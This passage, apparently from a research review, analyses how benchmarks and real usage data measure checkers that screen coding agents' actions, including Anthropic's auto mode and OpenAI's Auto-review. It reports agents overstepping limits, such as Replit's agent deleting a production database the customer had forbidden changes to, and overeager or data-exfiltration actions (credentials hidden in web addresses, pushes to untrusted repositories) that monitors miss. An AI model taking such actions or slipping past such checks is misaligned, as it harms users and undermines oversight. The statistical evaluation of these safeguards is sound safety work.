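Counting categories is a simpler way to look for gaps. Young and Moody found that six of their 22 categories of malicious code each appear in at least seven of the 13 sets they reviewed. The six include ransomware, spyware and phishing, which are easy to describe in a short request and familiar from public reports.

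Four attack categories appear in only one or two test sets. Only ASTRA has a category for firmware attacks, with about 50 prompts. Attacks on hardware, including those that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing, appear in CySecBench (about 400 prompts) and ASTRA (about 40). Attacks on internet-connected devices appear in the same two sets, and supply-chain attacks appear in RedCode and ASTRA. These counts are rough estimates. The number of sources matters as much as the number of prompts, because CySecBench's hardware prompts were all built the same way, and any quirk of that method affects nearly the whole category.

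Writing more prompts would not fill all of these gaps. A firmware exploit usually requires a copy of the device's software and a way to debug it, and some hardware attacks depend on the state of the processor. Young and Moody suggest that agents working over many steps would test such harms better than a single request for code. Yet ten of the thirteen sets use only single-message prompts, and just one, MOCHA, spreads a malicious request over a conversation. Earlier work they cite found that spreading a request out in this way can change refusal rates by up to 50 percentage points. Tool-call sets fill a little of the gap, since supply-chain attacks are one of the four families that Fu and colleagues wrote for their study of API routers.

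A checker's score can depend heavily on which categories of attack the test set includes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, the checker in its coding agent Codex. Auto-review blocked 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to outside services. When the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it blocked 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers say that Auto-review allowed most of the additional missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with its judgment. If so, part of the drop reflects a disagreement about how the cases were labelled.

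### What agents do in real use

Real agent traffic is very different from a test set in which half the cases are malicious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software through the company's public API. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are harmless.

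These figures are approximate because Claude classified the calls and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting them. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks that need many calls, such as coding. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts, which were among the riskiest calls, were safety tests.

Most benchmarks test agents in artificial environments. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and found that 34 run in a sandbox and 26 give the agent only a limited set of tools. They conclude that the benchmarks cover a broad range of risks but use immature methods.

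Public incident reports give some idea of which harms occur in practice. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept 199 that they could verify and in which the agent's own action caused the harm. The table compares the two largest groups.

| | Harm in real use | Researchers' demonstrations |
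|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| Involving an attacker | 10 | 88 |
| Involving prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

In real use, the most common causes of incidents were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking high-impact actions without a check such as a confirmation or a limit (21). In one case, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database while the customer had forbidden changes.

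The catalogue of incidents is evidence that test sets made only of attacks leave out most of the harm that people report, but it doesn't show that attacks are rare. A theft may go unnoticed more easily than a deleted database, and a company that notices one may not publish it. The catalogue also excludes incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, so it can't show how common deliberate misuse is. Nobody knows how many calls agents made in total, so the rate of harm per call can't be calculated from the reports.

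Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Replications without an attacker led to harm in 20% to 31% of runs, depending on the model, and every model had a lower rate of harm from prompt injections. Selective reporting therefore doesn't fully explain the imbalance in the public reports. However, the injections in these tests were already public, and developers may have trained their models to resist them, whereas a real attacker could try new ones.

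### Anthropic's three data sets

Anthropic used both real and synthetic cases to evaluate auto mode. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Data set | Source | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | 0.4% falsely blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions in which an employee denied the action or it was flagged afterwards | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
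| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Generated cases, many of them disguised | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

The interval for the overeager actions is wide because there are so few of them. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Nine misses in 52 give 9.4% to 29.7%. Narrowing this to about five points either side would take some 220 actions. Nine is the whole number of misses closest to 17%, but the published figure may be an average over several runs. The 6.6% miss rate for the quick first stage can't come from a single run, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

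The interval accounts for chance but not for how the actions were selected. The set includes an overeager action only if someone noticed it, and employees probably notice obvious dangers more often than subtle ones. If the classifier also catches obvious dangers more often, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also tuned auto mode on these actions. The set can show that the classifier misses a substantial share of real overeager actions, but not whether that share is closer to a tenth or a third. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81% on AmPermBench's deliberately vague requests.

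The synthetic set gives a more precise miss rate, but only for synthetic attempts at data theft, such as posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted repository or hiding credentials in a web address. It can't show how often the classifier would miss real thefts, because its designers chose the mix of techniques and disguises. The interval around the rate may also be too narrow, since cases that use the same technique are likely to succeed or fail together.

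The 10,000 real calls give the best evidence on false blocks, at least for Anthropic's own staff. Customers may see a different rate. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository in use as trusted, so it may block more legitimate calls for customers who haven't specified which other services belong to their organisation. Anthropic also doesn't say whether anyone checked that all 10,000 calls were harmless, so some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct.

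A low false-block rate per call can still add up over a long task. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block if false blocks were independent, though each one usually requires only a retry. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. A 0.4% false-block rate would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 calls. But Gusto's figure includes correct blocks and Anthropic gives no session lengths, so the figure isn't enough to confirm the rate.

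False-block rates also depend on which calls the tester counts. OpenAI gives an example from its own use of Codex in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed but 0.07% of all actions. Comparing Anthropic's 0.4% with either figure requires knowing how many of its 10,000 calls went to the classifier.

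Trębacz and colleagues similarly used real traffic to measure approval rates and synthetic cases to measure misses. They explain that dangerous situations are too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and auto mode blocked 83% of real ones. These figures don't show that Auto-review is better, because the two sets have different origins and the interval for auto mode extends to about 91%.

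### When dangerous calls are rare

None of the three data sets shows how many real calls are dangerous. The table below therefore uses assumed numbers of dangerous calls, together with auto mode's published rates of 17% missed and 0.4% falsely blocked.

| Dangerous calls per 10,000 (assumed) | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
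| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,150 | 850 | 20 | 99.5% |

With 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, auto mode would make about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. In the last row, half the calls are dangerous, as in a typical balanced test set, and nearly every block is correct. The classifier is the same in every row and only the share of dangerous calls changes, so precision measured on such a test set is almost useless for predicting precision in use.

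If $\pi$ is the share of calls that are dangerous, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-block rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When the share of calls that are dangerous ($\pi$) is small, precision, the share of blocked calls that are dangerous, depends mainly on the ratio of $\pi$ to the false-block rate ($f$). With 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30%, the two ends of its interval, lowers precision only from 18% to 15%. The quick first stage has a false-block rate of 8.5%, so on the same 10,000 calls it would wrongly block about 850 to stop nine dangerous ones.

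A checker with 17% precision can still be useful. Five retries may be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a production database, but not of a scratch file. To judge this, a developer needs some idea of how severe the dangerous calls are, as well as how common.

Real test sets also stay small because dangerous calls are rare. If 10 in 10,000 calls are dangerous, someone would have to examine about 52,000 calls to find 52 dangerous ones, and about 220,000 to narrow the interval to five points on either side. Anthropic avoided this work by starting from actions that someone had already denied or flagged, but this introduced the selection bias described above.

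### The study of 1,053 testers

A miss rate is easier to interpret when compared with the miss rate of the alternative, which for most Claude Code users was approving each action themselves. Anthropic measured the miss rate for manual approval in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. The testers worked on a coding task in a specially prepared environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Each saw one clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt, and approving it had no effect.

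Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The table is worked out from the published counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The testers also added little to auto mode, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed. Their attention seems to have declined during the session, as they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

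The 13.6% probably understates how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The decline over the session is consistent with Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, where users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem able to review an agent's proposals when decisions are infrequent and look important. The study is therefore better evidence about habitual clicking than about careful review. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic accepted that switching to it could leave someone who checks every action carefully worse off.

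Auto mode's 89% comes from commands that were clearly dangerous, so it doesn't apply to actions whose danger depends on what the user authorised. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands made up the 1,053 cases. If there were only a few dozen, the figure is less certain than it would be with 1,053 different commands.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It includes only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database.

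Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested. Unlike the tester study, this comparison includes real projects and harms that nobody planted.

But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have appeared in the flagged part of 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

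The two groups of users may also differ. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced or may have avoided it for delicate work. Manual approval also doesn't mean that someone reviewed every command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

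Comparing the modes per session puts auto mode at a disadvantage, because its sessions tend to run longer without interruption and so give the agent more opportunities to do damage. A comparison per action might favour auto mode more strongly. To separate the effect of the checker from other differences between the modes, Anthropic would have to assign users to the two modes at random and count serious harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.
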